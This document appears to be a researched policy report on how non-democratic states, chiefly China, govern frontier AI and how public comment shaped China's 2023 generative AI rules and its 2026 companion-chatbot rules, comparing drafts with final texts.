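# Frontier AI governance in non-democratic states and the role of public input

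## Regime types, public input and frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, draft a contract and help plan an experiment. Governments regulate these models, and some also fund them. Many of these governments are non-democratic, meaning their rulers cannot lose office through free, competitive elections. The term covers one-party states, states that hold elections but control them, and monarchies where the monarch governs, such as Saudi Arabia. It excludes monarchies such as Denmark and Sweden, where voters can remove the government. Public input is any route by which people outside government affect a decision, such as written comments, hearings, citizens' assemblies, elections, lawsuits, protest or press criticism. Non-democratic states lack competitive elections, but they vary in which of the other routes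 they allow.

The most capable AI models keep changing, so a law about frontier AI needs a measurable proxy for "most capable". Lawmakers often choose training compute, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP (one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication). A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying a model's parameters by the number of text fragments in its training data, and then by six. For example, a hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments would take 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Much of the appeal for regulators is that developers can calculate this before training starts. But engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the models its drafters had in mind. Some rules use model size or benchmark rank instead.

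Governments make roughly five kinds of decision about frontier models. They decide what developers may train, and on which data and chips. They decide what developers may release, after which tests, and whether they may publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. They also decide whether models, chips or know-how may be exported, what funding to provide, including subsidies, state data centres and cheap power, and what developers must disclose to the regulator and to the public. Outsiders' chances of influencing a decision differ a good deal from one kind to another. A release rule normally exists at some point as a draft that officials can publish, whereas the public tends to learn of a state fund's stake in a data centre from an announcement.

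Who makes decisions about frontier AI depends partly on how the economy and the executive work. Under state capitalism, the state steers firms and investment through ownership, funds, credit or party control, so the government that regulates an AI company may also own part of it. Executive concentration means that a leader, party centre or cabinet makes the decisions and no legislature or court can effectively overrule them. Technocratic decision-making leaves policy to officials, scientists and standards bodies, whom the government chooses for their expertise, rather than to elected representatives. A state can have all three features at once, and democracies have some of them too. These features can conflict, as when a leader abandons a standard that experts may have spent a year developing.

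### How states are classed

The usual source for regime types is the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, which collects scores on hundreds of features of politics, from press censorship to election violence. Typically, five or more country experts rate each feature, so that no one person's opinion determines the score. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses these scores to sort countries into four types.

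A closed autocracy holds no multiparty election for the head of government. According to Our World in Data's guide to the scheme, an electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections, but its citizens lack some of the freedoms, such as expression and association, that would make the vote meaningful. An electoral democracy holds free and fair elections. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that restrain the executive, civil liberties, and equality before the law. Both kinds of autocracy count as non-democratic. Nord and colleagues counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's people living in the autocracies.

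The table orders the cases by their score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with checks on the executive. The last column gives the deliberative component, a separate score for how far a government justifies its decisions in public, consults, and respects counterarguments.

| Case | Type at the end of 2025 | Liberal Democracy Index | Deliberative component |
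|---|---|---|---|
| China | Closed autocracy | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Vietnam | Closed autocracy | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Kazakhstan | Electoral autocracy | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| United States | Electoral democracy (borderline liberal) | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Taiwan | Liberal democracy | 0.70 | 0.86 |
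| European Union | Not a state; its members range from liberal democracy to electoral autocracy | no score | no score |

More democratic regime types do not always score higher. Russia holds multiparty elections but scores below Vietnam, which has none for its executive. In the last column, Vietnam and the United States are effectively level on deliberation, since the gap of 0.01 is far smaller than the uncertainty of about 0.12 on each figure. That score partly reflects how widely leaders consult at elite levels, so a ruling party that debates a lot within its upper ranks could presumably score well without consulting the public. Even so, a closed autocracy may still consult the public.

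The United States is a borderline case, unlike any of the six autocracies, and is the only one of the eight countries that changed type during 2025. Its index score fell from 0.75 to 0.57, the largest one-year drop in US records going back to 1789, and it lost the liberal democracy classification it had held for over 50 years. Nord and colleagues found the worst decline in legislative constraints on the president, a measure that fell by a third in one year. The experts do not fully agree, and V-Dem gives a likely range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the new score. The election indicators still describe the 2024 vote, because V-Dem rates elections only in years that have one. All the scores are as of 31 December 2025. On these scores, the United States remains a democracy, but power is increasingly concentrated in the executive, which matters whenever someone uses the country as the democratic benchmark.

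Of the European Union's 27 members, 17 are liberal democracies, nine are electoral democracies, and one, Hungary, is an electoral autocracy. Five of the 17 (Austria, Cyprus, France, Italy and Lithuania) are close enough to the threshold that they might be electoral democracies instead.

### Five degrees of participation

Regime type does not determine how much say people get over a particular decision. To describe this, practitioners use a scale launched in 1998 by the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a professional body for people who run consultations. Each of the scale's five steps comes with a promise to the public. The examples below all concern an imaginary ministry that wants a rule on who may publish open-weight models.

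| Step | What the organiser promises | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | To keep people informed | The ministry posts the finished rule with a two-page explanation. |
| Consult | To listen, acknowledge concerns, and report how comments influenced the decision | The ministry posts a draft, takes comments for 30 days, and publishes a list of what it changed and why. |
| Involve | To work with people throughout, so that the options reflect their concerns | Before any draft exists, officials hold workshops with developers, teachers and victims of AI-made fake images, then return to them with each option. |
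| Collaborate | To seek advice on the solution and use as much of it as possible | A joint panel of residents and officials writes the rule, and the ministry explains each line it does not accept. |
| Empower | To carry out what the public decides | Voters choose between two versions in a referendum, and the ministry enacts the winner. |

IAP2 holds that each step on the scale can be legitimate, depending on the goals, the time available, the resources and how worried people are, so it does not rank the steps from bad to good. The top step is rare anywhere because few public bodies have the power to promise the public "We will implement what you decide" (IAP2, 2022). The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Spectrum of engagement* explains that the law generally bars agencies from handing their decision authority to anyone else.

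Most of the formal consultation in the cases is notice and comment, in which officials publish a draft rule and invite written comments before making it final. By IAP2's wording, a comment period reaches the second step, "consult", only if the organiser afterwards reports what effect the comments had, however many it received.

Democracies often fail this test. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, applied the scale to AI consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia, adding two steps, "acknowledge" and "responsive", between consult and involve. They placed all three governments at "acknowledge". Colombia is the starkest case. Its science ministry opened comments on a national AI roadmap on 29 January 2024, closed them on 6 February with 73 responses, and published the final version six days later. The ministry credited citizens with improving the text, but Aaronson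 and Moreno found that the final version kept the draft's structure and content, with no changes marked. Their verdict on Australia looks a bit harsh, because officials there published an account of what they had heard and set up a temporary expert group after people had asked for specialist oversight.

The scale is also limited because it grades what an organiser promises, and policy may later change much more or much less than that promise suggests. IAP2 (2026) has been asking practitioners about a revision that would add degrees of influence.

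### Why rulers who need no votes consult

Consultative authoritarianism is rule without competitive elections in which the government still asks for public views, either to improve policy or to win acceptance. It is common enough that political scientists no longer treat it as a contradiction. In 2011, Baogang He and Mark Warren described how such regimes combine authoritarian rule with elections, consultative forums, parties and legislatures, which most people associate with democracy. The extent of consultation varies even among neighbours. *Public Feedback in Authoritarian Regimes*, a conference paper on the six Gulf monarchies, ranks Kuwait high for its formal channels of feedback and others lower. Such channels include appointed or partly elected councils as well as elected assemblies.

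Rulers have practical reasons to consult the public, most obviously to get information. Officials who depend on their superiors for promotion tend to report success, and where the press is compliant and no opposition party exists, nobody contradicts them. An open call for comments is an easy way to bypass these officials. Brussee (2026), in *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance*, summarizes earlier research finding that some Chinese localities had to consult because a policy had failed. He also cites Dimitar Gueorguiev's *Retrofitting Leninism* (2021), which found that consultation can bring policy closer to public opinion. A party that doesn't have to win elections may still want this, since unpopular rules are harder to enforce.

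Rulers also consult to gain acceptance. The best evidence is an experiment in *Consultative Authoritarianism and Its Limits* (2017), in which Truex showed a random selection of Chinese internet users the new online portals for taking part in the work of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Those users reported more satisfaction with the regime, and a stronger sense that the government responds to people, than users who had not seen the portals. But the gain appeared only among less educated, politically excluded citizens. This limits what the finding implies for AI policy, because the people who comment on a technical draft are probably mostly educated and well connected. The experiment also measured only how people felt about the portals' existence, so it is unclear whether the goodwill survives once someone has sent in a comment and heard nothing back.

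National governments also have trouble with their own local officials. Provinces often carry out the capital's rules in their own way, and scholars call the gap between the order and the result agency loss. According to research Brussee collects, consultation can narrow this gap by bringing central and local interests closer together and winning over the lower-level people who must do the work.

The remaining motive for seeking outside comments is to settle disputes within the central government. Ministries disagree, and without a legislature that can force a decision, a dispute may drag on for years. Comments can break the deadlock by giving one side new arguments or showing that others share its concern. Kornreich, Vertinsky and Potter described this in a 2012 study of China's health-care reform. Brussee thinks it explains more about Chinese internet regulation than pressure from society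 does, and his main example is the 2023 rules on generative AI. Using comments this way also gives officials a motive to rig the consultation. Some Chinese bureaucracies supported deliberation only as far as it suited them, for instance by inviting only scholars who already agreed with them.

Rulers with any of these motives can still choose whether to consult in each case. In the studies Brussee reviews, some authorities consulted when support for a project was uncertain and didn't when support was assured, and some localities consulted mainly for their image. Gueorguiev raises a deeper difficulty, which is that consultation can make a policy more legitimate without changing its text. Anyone who judges consultation by how citizens feel afterwards will count this as a success. Brussee complains that most research on the subject has done roughly that, and that few scholars have looked at how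 consultation affects a policy's text.

### Four questions for each case

Asking the same four questions in the same order about each case makes it possible to compare a Chinese regulator's draft with a Gulf investment or an American executive order.

1. Who decided? A useful answer names the body that settled the matter, which is often not the one that signed the document, and says whether a court or legislature could have overruled it.

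2. When could outsiders speak? People who speak before officials have fixed the options can change the options. With notice and comment they normally see a draft late, after ministries have finished arguing among themselves. Sometimes they hear only of the result. It also matters who received an invitation, since companies and scholars may sit in closed meetings long before a draft appears.

3. What changed as a result? The best evidence is a comparison of the draft with the final text. It is still imperfect evidence, because a clause that disappears after a comment period may owe its end to a rival ministry or a phone call from a large company.

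4. What can a person who objects do? The possibilities include suing, appealing to the regulator, voting against the government, writing to a newspaper and protesting in the street. Each has a price, and in some states the price is prison.

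## China's 2023 generative AI rules and what public comment changed

On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and AI regulator, published draft rules for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. This was just over four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The public had until 10 May to comment. The CAC posted the final text on 13 July, though some accounts give 10 July, the date on the document itself (China Law Translate, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). The rules took effect on 15 August. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) describes them as the first binding rules anywhere written specifically for generative AI. The CAC went from draft to final text in about three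 months, while a law passed by the National People's Congress can take several years.

The final text was much softer than the draft, which few people had expected. Ten experts contributed to an online forum on the draft that April, and Brussee notes that none of them explicitly raised the possibility of a major overhaul. One seemed unlikely because scholars described the CAC as focused almost entirely on security and powerful enough to sideline other ministries. Earlier research on Chinese lawmaking had also suggested that little can change once a draft is public.

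Some of that strength comes from the CAC's status as both a party and a state body. In practice it is a Communist Party institution under the party's Central Propaganda Department, but it issues regulations and punishes companies under a state "nameplate". Its party standing seems to give it authority over ministries that answer to the State Council, China's cabinet. It follows administrative law when it regulates, which makes its orders look more legitimate. Brussee found that the CAC has never opened a document issued under its party name to public comment, and it publishes no list of its responsibilities or internal departments.

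### What the CAC changed

The table compares the draft with the final rules. The draft's wording comes from the English version in AGORA, a database of AI laws, titled *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). The table's account of the final provisions draws on two comparisons by lawyers and legal scholars, Sun and Zeng's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* and Duan, Cai and Jin's *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* (2023).

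| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public (Art. 2) | Services to the public in mainland China. Organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt (Art. 2) |
| Accuracy of output | Output must be "true and accurate" (Art. 4) | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
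| Training data | Providers ensure that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse (Art. 7) | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities (Art. 7) |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public (Art. 6) | Only for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
| Banned output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur (Art. 15) | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it, with no three-month deadline (Art. 14) |
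| Users' identity | Users must give their real identity (Art. 9) | No such clause |
| Users' data | No profiling of users from what they type, and no passing it to others (Art. 11) | No ban on profiling. Providers may not pass inputs on unlawfully (Art. 11) |
| Penalties | Suspension or termination of the service, plus a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | Suspension, with no fine (Art. 21) |
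| Foreign services | No clause on blocking them | The CAC can have other agencies block services that break Chinese rules (Art. 20) |
| Title and signatories | "Measures", from the CAC | "Interim Measures", from the CAC and six other agencies |

The most important change is that, under the final text, the regulator judges a provider mostly by what it did to prevent bad output, rather than by what its system produced, as the draft proposed. No developer could have met the draft's standard, because whether an output is false often depends on how someone uses it. Brussee borrows an example from Jeremy Daum of China Law Translate, in which a drawing of a dragon is fake because dragons do not exist, but can still be a true picture of folklore.

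The final rules eased providers' obligations only in part. Article 5 of the draft held providers responsible as the producers of whatever their systems generated. Sun and Zeng point out that Article 9 of the final text still holds them responsible as "producers of online information content", a category the CAC defined in 2019. They think the category's exact reach may become clear only when the CAC investigates someone. Brussee describes the new standard as a duty to take "sufficient measures" against undesired content, a description that fits the clauses on accuracy and training data better than it fits Article 9.

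The scope also may have shrunk less than it seems. Sun and Zeng (2023) argued in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, an earlier analysis of the draft, that the usual English translation of Article 2 was misleading and that the Chinese text already covered only products offered to the public. If they were right, the CAC clarified a limit that its drafters had always intended. The clarification still helped companies a lot. For example, a bank that wanted a chatbot for its own staff could not tell from the draft whether the rules applied to it, and the final text settled this.

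The fine was never much of a deterrent. Zhang (2023), in *China*, a note for the Law Library of Congress, put the maximum of 100,000 yuan at about $13,920. The fine applied only where no existing law already set a penalty, and dropping it left the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law and the data protection laws in place.

The final rules kept the draft's core political requirements. Output must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and must not incite subversion or glorify terrorism. Sun and Zeng read the final text as extending these duties to users, which the draft had not done. Providers whose services could shape public opinion must still pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. By 4 September 2023, less than a month after the rules took effect, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and received approval to offer their services.

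Companies gained the most from the revision, in some places at the expense of users. The clearest case is the removal of the ban on profiling users. Duan and colleagues defend the new wording on user data as closer to the consent principle in China's privacy law, and they note that it gives companies more room to improve their models with what users type. The CAC also deleted a duty to provide information that could affect users' trust or choices, such as descriptions of the training data, and instead required providers to explain their data and algorithms to inspectors.

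Other additions read more like industrial policy than regulation. The draft had one sentence supporting innovation. The final text gives development and security equal weight, encourages companies to share computing resources, and promises to open more public data for training. Duan and colleagues connect these clauses to American restrictions on advanced chips. Much of this work belongs to three of the six new signatories: the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning, and the science and industry ministries. The other three were the education ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator.

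The word "interim" in the title probably means the rules were a trial. Zou and Zhang explain that Chinese lawmakers often use interim rules to test an approach before they write a more permanent law. The authorities were therefore still free to loosen the rules further or tighten them.

### Who asked for the changes

The CAC published none of the comments, so outsiders do not know how many it received or who sent them, and can rely only on what people said publicly at the time.

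Some public proposals closely match the final text. According to Sun and Zeng, seven Chinese scholars suggested limiting security assessments to services that could shape public opinion, and Article 17 now does this. Companies and lawyers objected that nobody could guarantee the truth of training data taken from the open internet or generated by other models, and the CAC replaced "ensure" with "take effective measures to improve". Brussee adds that Chinese experts who published critical articles on the draft also sent them to the CAC and asked for a softer approach that would protect technological development.

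Sun and Zeng write that feedback from Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, Yitu, Megvii and CloudWalk "appears" to have influenced the revision, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. They also list research institutes affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, one of the six agencies that later co-signed the rules. Such an institute can comment as a member of the public while its parent ministry argues the same point inside the government, which makes it hard to tell which of them persuaded the CAC.

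None of these accounts names an ordinary user, an artist or a consumer group, though some may have submitted comments. If any of them asked to keep the ban on profiling, the regulators did not do so.

The timing is also odd. Sun and Zeng report that the CAC approved the rules internally on 23 May, only thirteen days after comments closed. It published them seven weeks later, perhaps because it first had to get the other six agencies to agree. If the text of 23 May was already close to the final one, officials had read the comments and rewritten the rules in less than two weeks, which is more plausible if they already knew what the companies wanted.

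### How a comment period works

China's Legislation Law of 2000 formally gave citizens a right to take part in lawmaking. In 2018 the State Council required public comment on virtually all major new regulations. The CAC has invited comments on some drafts since at least 2016. Since 2019 it has also done so systematically for lesser documents, where the legal requirements are weaker.

The public comment period is normally 30 days for administrative regulations, which the State Council issues, and for departmental rules, which ministries and bodies like the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issue. People can comment by email or letter. The CAC's notice for its draft rules on companion chatbots, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), gave an email address and a street address in Beijing. The Ministry of Justice also runs an online portal for comments on legislative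 documents.

Commenters normally hear nothing after submitting a comment. The CAC usually holds one round, has no procedure for a back-and-forth, and never publishes the comments it receives. Brussee suggests that it start publishing overviews of how it used them. Because the CAC gave no such account, the 2023 consultation fell short of "consult" on IAP2's scale, but the text of the rules changed far more than Colombia's AI roadmap did.

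People who still object to a rule once it is final have few options. Chinese law does not let them sue to have a departmental rule struck down. Users can complain to the provider about a particular output or report it to the authorities, but neither reopens the rule for revision.

Other parts of the Chinese government follow the same basic procedure. Balla and Xie (2023), in *The Durability of Governance Reform*, audited dozens of central ministries and provincial governments in 2014 and again in 2021, and found that these bodies routinely published drafts for comment in both years. They wrote that more research was necessary before anyone could conclude that the procedure brings "more than a veneer of transparency".

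*Notice the comment?* (Balla, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, examined whether officials respond to public comments, using draft policies, comments and government responses for more than a thousand policies. According to the 2022 working paper of the same title, the cases run from 2004 to 2020 and come from central, provincial and municipal government. Central bodies appeared less responsive than local ones, which is a reason not to expect much response from the CAC, a central body. However, the study would have trouble capturing an agency that publishes neither comments nor replies. Responding to a comment is also different from acting on it, and the CAC rewrote a rule in 2023 without publicly replying to anyone.

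Officials also complain that the comments they receive are too few and of poor quality. Brussee worries about a downward spiral in which people stop commenting because their comments seem to have no effect, and officials then take public consultation less seriously.

### Twenty-five drafts and their final versions

To find out whether the 2023 rules were an exception, Brussee compared drafts with final texts across the CAC's whole output from 2014, when the State Council put it in charge of online content, through the end of 2023. He found 49 final documents and 33 drafts. Eight drafts had no final version yet, which left 25 pairs. He studied only one agency because ministries differ in budget and working habits. The CAC also looked like a worst case for consultation because it was powerful and had firm views.

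He measured change with two standard formulas that run from 0 (nothing in common) to 1. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. If a draft uses 10 distinct words and the final version uses 12, with 8 in both, together they use 10 + 12 − 8 = 14. The similarity is then 8/14, or 0.57.

Cosine similarity uses word counts, so frequent words dominate the result. Suppose a draft contains two words, each used ten times, and the final version keeps them all and adds four new words, once each. The cosine similarity is 200 / (√200 × √204), or 0.99, so the two texts look almost identical. The Jaccard similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. Regulations constantly repeat words like "provider", and a single new term can matter a lot, so the Jaccard figure is arguably more useful. Brussee reports both, as a check.

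He then tested four hypotheses.

**The CAC's own preferences.** Brussee expected more change where the CAC had weaker views of its own. He classed censorship, the security of critical infrastructure and rules about the CAC's own powers as topics with strong preferences, AI and data exports as moderate, and consumer protection as weak. The median Jaccard similarity was 0.53 for documents where preferences were weak and 0.78 where they were strong. So the CAC rewrote its rules on what personal data an app may collect much more heavily than its rules on what people may post. (One of the article's subheadings has this result backwards, but the figures and the conclusion are clear.)

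**Social contention.** Overall, he found no meaningful difference in how much officials gave way on contentious and quieter topics. But contentious topics differed from each other. Rules on online censorship barely changed after comment, while those on personal data changed a good deal. His explanation is that arguments about personal data mostly set users against companies, whereas anyone who objects to censorship is objecting to the state.

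Draft and final texts tended to be less similar when more agencies issued the document, with a correlation of −0.25 on the Jaccard measure and −0.38 on the cosine measure. He had expected other ministries to make little difference, given the CAC's reputation. The main exception was the 2022 Cybersecurity Review Measures, which hardly changed even though 13 agencies issued them together, possibly because they concern national security. The correlation is much stronger without that document.

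Eight of the 25 documents dealt with a new technology or a new way of regulating. They changed about as much as the rest, although a regulator new to a field might be expected to listen more to public comments.

The 2023 rules are the second most heavily amended document in the CAC's history and have the second-highest number of signatories. Few documents were published sooner after comments closed. They fit the pattern for the number of agencies. The other new fields do not support novelty as an explanation for what happened to the rules.

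Brussee thinks the deeper reason was a conflict between the leadership's desire to control what people read and its desire to keep up with the United States. Companies could argue that slow development was itself a security risk. Some prominent scholars already held this view. Zou and Zhang cite the law professor Liming Wang, who argued that the greatest danger for China was falling behind technologically. A regulator can use such an argument to back down without giving up its priorities.

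He also describes a case in which the CAC eased its rules too late. In 2022 it introduced security assessments for companies that send data abroad. The rules overwhelmed its local offices, which granted only a handful of licences in the first year or two, and in 2024 the CAC effectively reversed many of the restrictions. Businesses had raised concerns, and the CAC could probably have avoided these problems by listening to them earlier.

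### How much of this was the comments?

The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. With 25 pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 in either direction to pass the usual 5% significance test, and neither of the correlations for issuing agencies does. Brussee has a sensible reason for removing the 2022 exception, and doing so strengthens the correlation, but in a sample this small one document can change the result a lot. He also had to make judgement calls. For instance, he counted regulations that the CAC drafted and the State Council issued as if they had five co-issuers. And since the CAC doesn't publish the comments, he had to guess which topics the public found contentious.

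Word counts also miss legal meaning. Replacing "ensure" with "take effective measures to improve" transformed a company's duties under Article 7 but changed only a few words. The formulas cannot distinguish a rule that became softer from one that became stricter. The sample also excludes eight drafts that have no final version. Some may have just been late, but if officials dropped any because of criticism, the sample would miss the biggest effect a comment could have.

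The hardest problem is working out what caused the changes. Any of the seven signatories could have asked for its own changes, and companies could have lobbied in private. Such lobbying has worked before. During the drafting of the E-Commerce Law, internet companies sent reports directly to the leadership and got their practices written into the draft. Brussee says that his data cannot establish causes, and that closed-door consultation may well matter more than public consultation.

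His study shows that, even at the CAC, a Chinese draft can still change a great deal after publication, which had been in doubt. The evidence that public comments caused the changes is much weaker. For 2023, it rests mainly on how closely the final text matches what scholars and companies publicly asked for. The match is close enough that some influence is likely, at least for experts and people backed by large companies.

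Teets (2024) ranks public comments below consultations as a way for citizens to influence Chinese policy. She finds that Xi Jinping has kept and expanded the comment process, but that his administration increasingly gathers information through more exclusive channels.

A recent policy involved both kinds of access. On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration, the agency in charge of data policy, published draft opinions on data rules for AI. Comments were due by 6 December. People had to send them by email and give their name, employer or other affiliation, and contact details, according to Kangxin's *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集* (2026). These requirements could discourage someone who works for a state university or an AI company and disagrees with the draft.

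An eleven-day comment period is short but not unusual for this agency. It allowed about a week for comment on a plan for industrial datasets in April 2026 and published the final version on 8 June, according to CSET's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial* (2026). It allowed a little over two weeks for its draft guidelines on registering data as property, according to National Law Review's *China's National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines for Data Property Registration* (2026). The 30-day norm covers regulations and departmental rules, but presumably not plans, guidelines or opinions.

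The November draft has twelve measures, listed in IT之家's *国家数据局：建立人工智能企业输出的风险防控机制，支持和鼓励为数据付费*, and several would matter to people outside the industry. A company could train AI on data it has acquired if the contract doesn't say how the data may be used, provided that it breaks no law and infringes nobody's rights. A company that later discovers a legal problem with its training data could still keep rights in the finished model, but would remain liable for the problem. AI companies that took reasonable precautions against harmful output could use them to reduce or escape liability, which is similar to the change of standard in 2023. The draft also encourages companies to offer writers and artists free AI tools and to explore longer-term ways of sharing the benefits with them.

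AI companies had a chance to discuss these rules almost six months before the draft appeared. On 4 June, the agency's head, Liu Liehong, chaired a meeting on the same subject with DeepSeek, ByteDance, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, along with academics and other specialists. In August he met seven more companies from the AI, computing and data sectors and said the agency would consider their proposals, according to MLex's *China data regulator weighs industry proposals on AI, data infrastructure* (2026). The guests in June included an expert from a publishing house. *【ＡＩ】數據局與阿里雲、騰訊等企業代表座談* (黃, 2026), a report for the Hong Kong news service etnet, lists no authors' or consumers' group among the participants.

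## Public concern about companion chatbots and job losses in China

In China, people can complain about a company more safely than about the state. Parents who dislike what a chatbot tells their children blame a business, and so do taxi drivers who lose fares to driverless cars. Officials risk little politically by siding with them. That fits Brussee's finding that the CAC made more concessions on personal data than on censorship.

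Companion chatbots play the same character over time, such as a best friend, a boyfriend or a pop idol. On 27 December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for "anthropomorphic interactive services", its name for AI that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally with users. The public could comment until 25 January 2026. On 10 April the CAC issued the final text jointly with the planning commission, the industry and police ministries and the market regulator. The rules took effect on 15 July.

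### Softer for companies, mostly stricter for children

The table compares the CAC's draft with the final text, as the law firm City-Yuwa (2026) translated it into Japanese.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that simulates a human personality and interacts emotionally with users (Art. 2) | Only sustained emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and study tools are exempt if they avoid it (Art. 2) | Softer |
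| Suicide and self-harm | A human takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact (Art. 11) | The provider intervenes, for example by offering help, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact (Art. 13) | Softer |
| Training on users' chats | Separate consent for all chats (Art. 15) | Separate consent only for chats that count as sensitive personal information (Art. 16) | Softer |
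| Older users | No imitating their relatives (Art. 13) | No such ban, but providers must give guidance and risk warnings (Art. 15) | Softer |
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent (Art. 12) | Banned (Art. 14) | Stricter |
| Other companions for minors | A guardian's consent for every minor (Art. 12) | A parent's or guardian's consent only for children under 14 (Art. 14) | Softer for ages 14 to 17 |
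| Output shown to minors | No separate clause | Nothing that might lead them to copy unsafe acts, feel extreme emotions or pick up bad habits (Art. 8) | Stricter |
| Registration | Minors and older users name a guardian or emergency contact (Art. 11) | All users give their age and a guardian or emergency contact (Art. 12) | Stricter |
| Fines | None beyond existing laws (Art. 29) | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 if someone's life or health suffers (Art. 30) | Stricter |

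*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, describes the final rules as softer than the draft overall but stronger on child protection. That is broadly right, but it counts the consent rule for under-14s as a stronger protection, when the rule is weaker for older teenagers. A 15-year-old can now use a virtual friend without a parent's consent, provided that regulators don't class friendship as one of the banned "intimate relationships". The final text also drops a provision that let guardians have a child's chat history deleted, though it does require a parent's consent before a company processes the personal data of a child under 14.

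The fine is a change from 2023, when the CAC dropped one from its draft. The regulators' power to stop a service from registering new users probably matters more than the fine.

The final text also has a longer list of political content that companions may not produce, a change unrelated to loneliness or addiction. The list includes incitement to subvert the state and "historical nihilism", the party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own.

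### Evidence about what caused the changes

Chinese policymakers most often cited an American case, in which the mother of a Florida teenager who killed himself sued the chatbot company Character.ai and Google. She alleged that one of Character.ai's characters had subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, write that the case came up frequently in Chinese policy discussions, although China had not yet had an equally publicised case of its own. They connect that attention to an official AI safety framework of September 2025, which listed dependence on humanlike AI as a risk. The draft followed three months later.

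China had smaller incidents too. On 19 June 2025 the Shanghai internet regulator summoned the operator of Dreamland AI, a popular companion app, over vulgar content and ordered it to improve its moderation, according to MLex's *China AI chatbot operator summoned by Shanghai regulator over content moderation failures* (2025). Jia and Long, lawyers at the firm Han Kun, wrote in January 2026 that "extreme" incidents reported in the media had sped up regulation, but named none. The law professor Lin Wei gave the official explanation of the draft on the CAC's social media account. In Global Times' summary, he wrote about risks to citizens' rights and to the "social ethical order" but cited no particular death or complaint.

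There is decent evidence of why the CAC wrote the rules, but much less of why it changed them between December and April, partly because the comments are again secret.

The best-documented change concerns training data. Almost all Chinese AI companies train on their users' conversations, and existing standards let them do so unless a user opts out. The draft would have made them get each user's consent first. Singer and Sheehan called this clause a prime candidate for softening or removal six weeks before the CAC softened it. Their forecast shows that the industry's interest in weakening the clause was obvious to outsiders, but not that anyone lobbied.

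The revision on human takeover matches a published criticism. Jeremy Daum of China Law Translate had warned that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. Staffing was also a problem, since an app with millions of users would need people on call at all hours. It is unclear whether the CAC acted on either objection.

The scholar Hong Yanqing had published a detailed proposal on the scope of the rules. He belongs to TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which writes the technical requirements behind AI rules. Under his test, an exchange would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions: the AI is actively recognising the user's emotions, the results affect its answers, and it replies in a "structured empathetic style". The CAC did not adopt this test and instead addressed scope by adding the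 word "sustained" and a list of exemptions.

No account identifies who asked for the ban on virtual partners for minors. The ban fits with China's existing limits on the time children may spend on video games. Parents' worries are easy to find in the official press. People's Daily's *15岁女生因情绪问题就医，反复提到“至关重要的朋友”，竟然是AI？* (2026) describes a 15-year-old patient at a Beijing psychiatric hospital whose "vital" friend turned out to be an AI. The newspaper's overseas edition (2026) quotes a mother whose son lost interest in playing outside and became irritable after chatting late into the night. But both articles came out in August, four months after the final text, so they are weak evidence that parents prompted the ban. They may reflect complaints that officials had heard earlier, but they also help build support for a policy the party had already adopted.

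A more plausible influence is a 2025 survey of 8,563 pupils by the China Youth and Children Research Center, reported by People's Daily. Of the pupils who used AI, 46.4% said they would take their troubles to it rather than to people around them. Regulators could have seen those figures while drafting, though nobody says they did. There is no public evidence of what led to the new fines or the removal of the ban on imitating older users' relatives.

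### How companies and users responded

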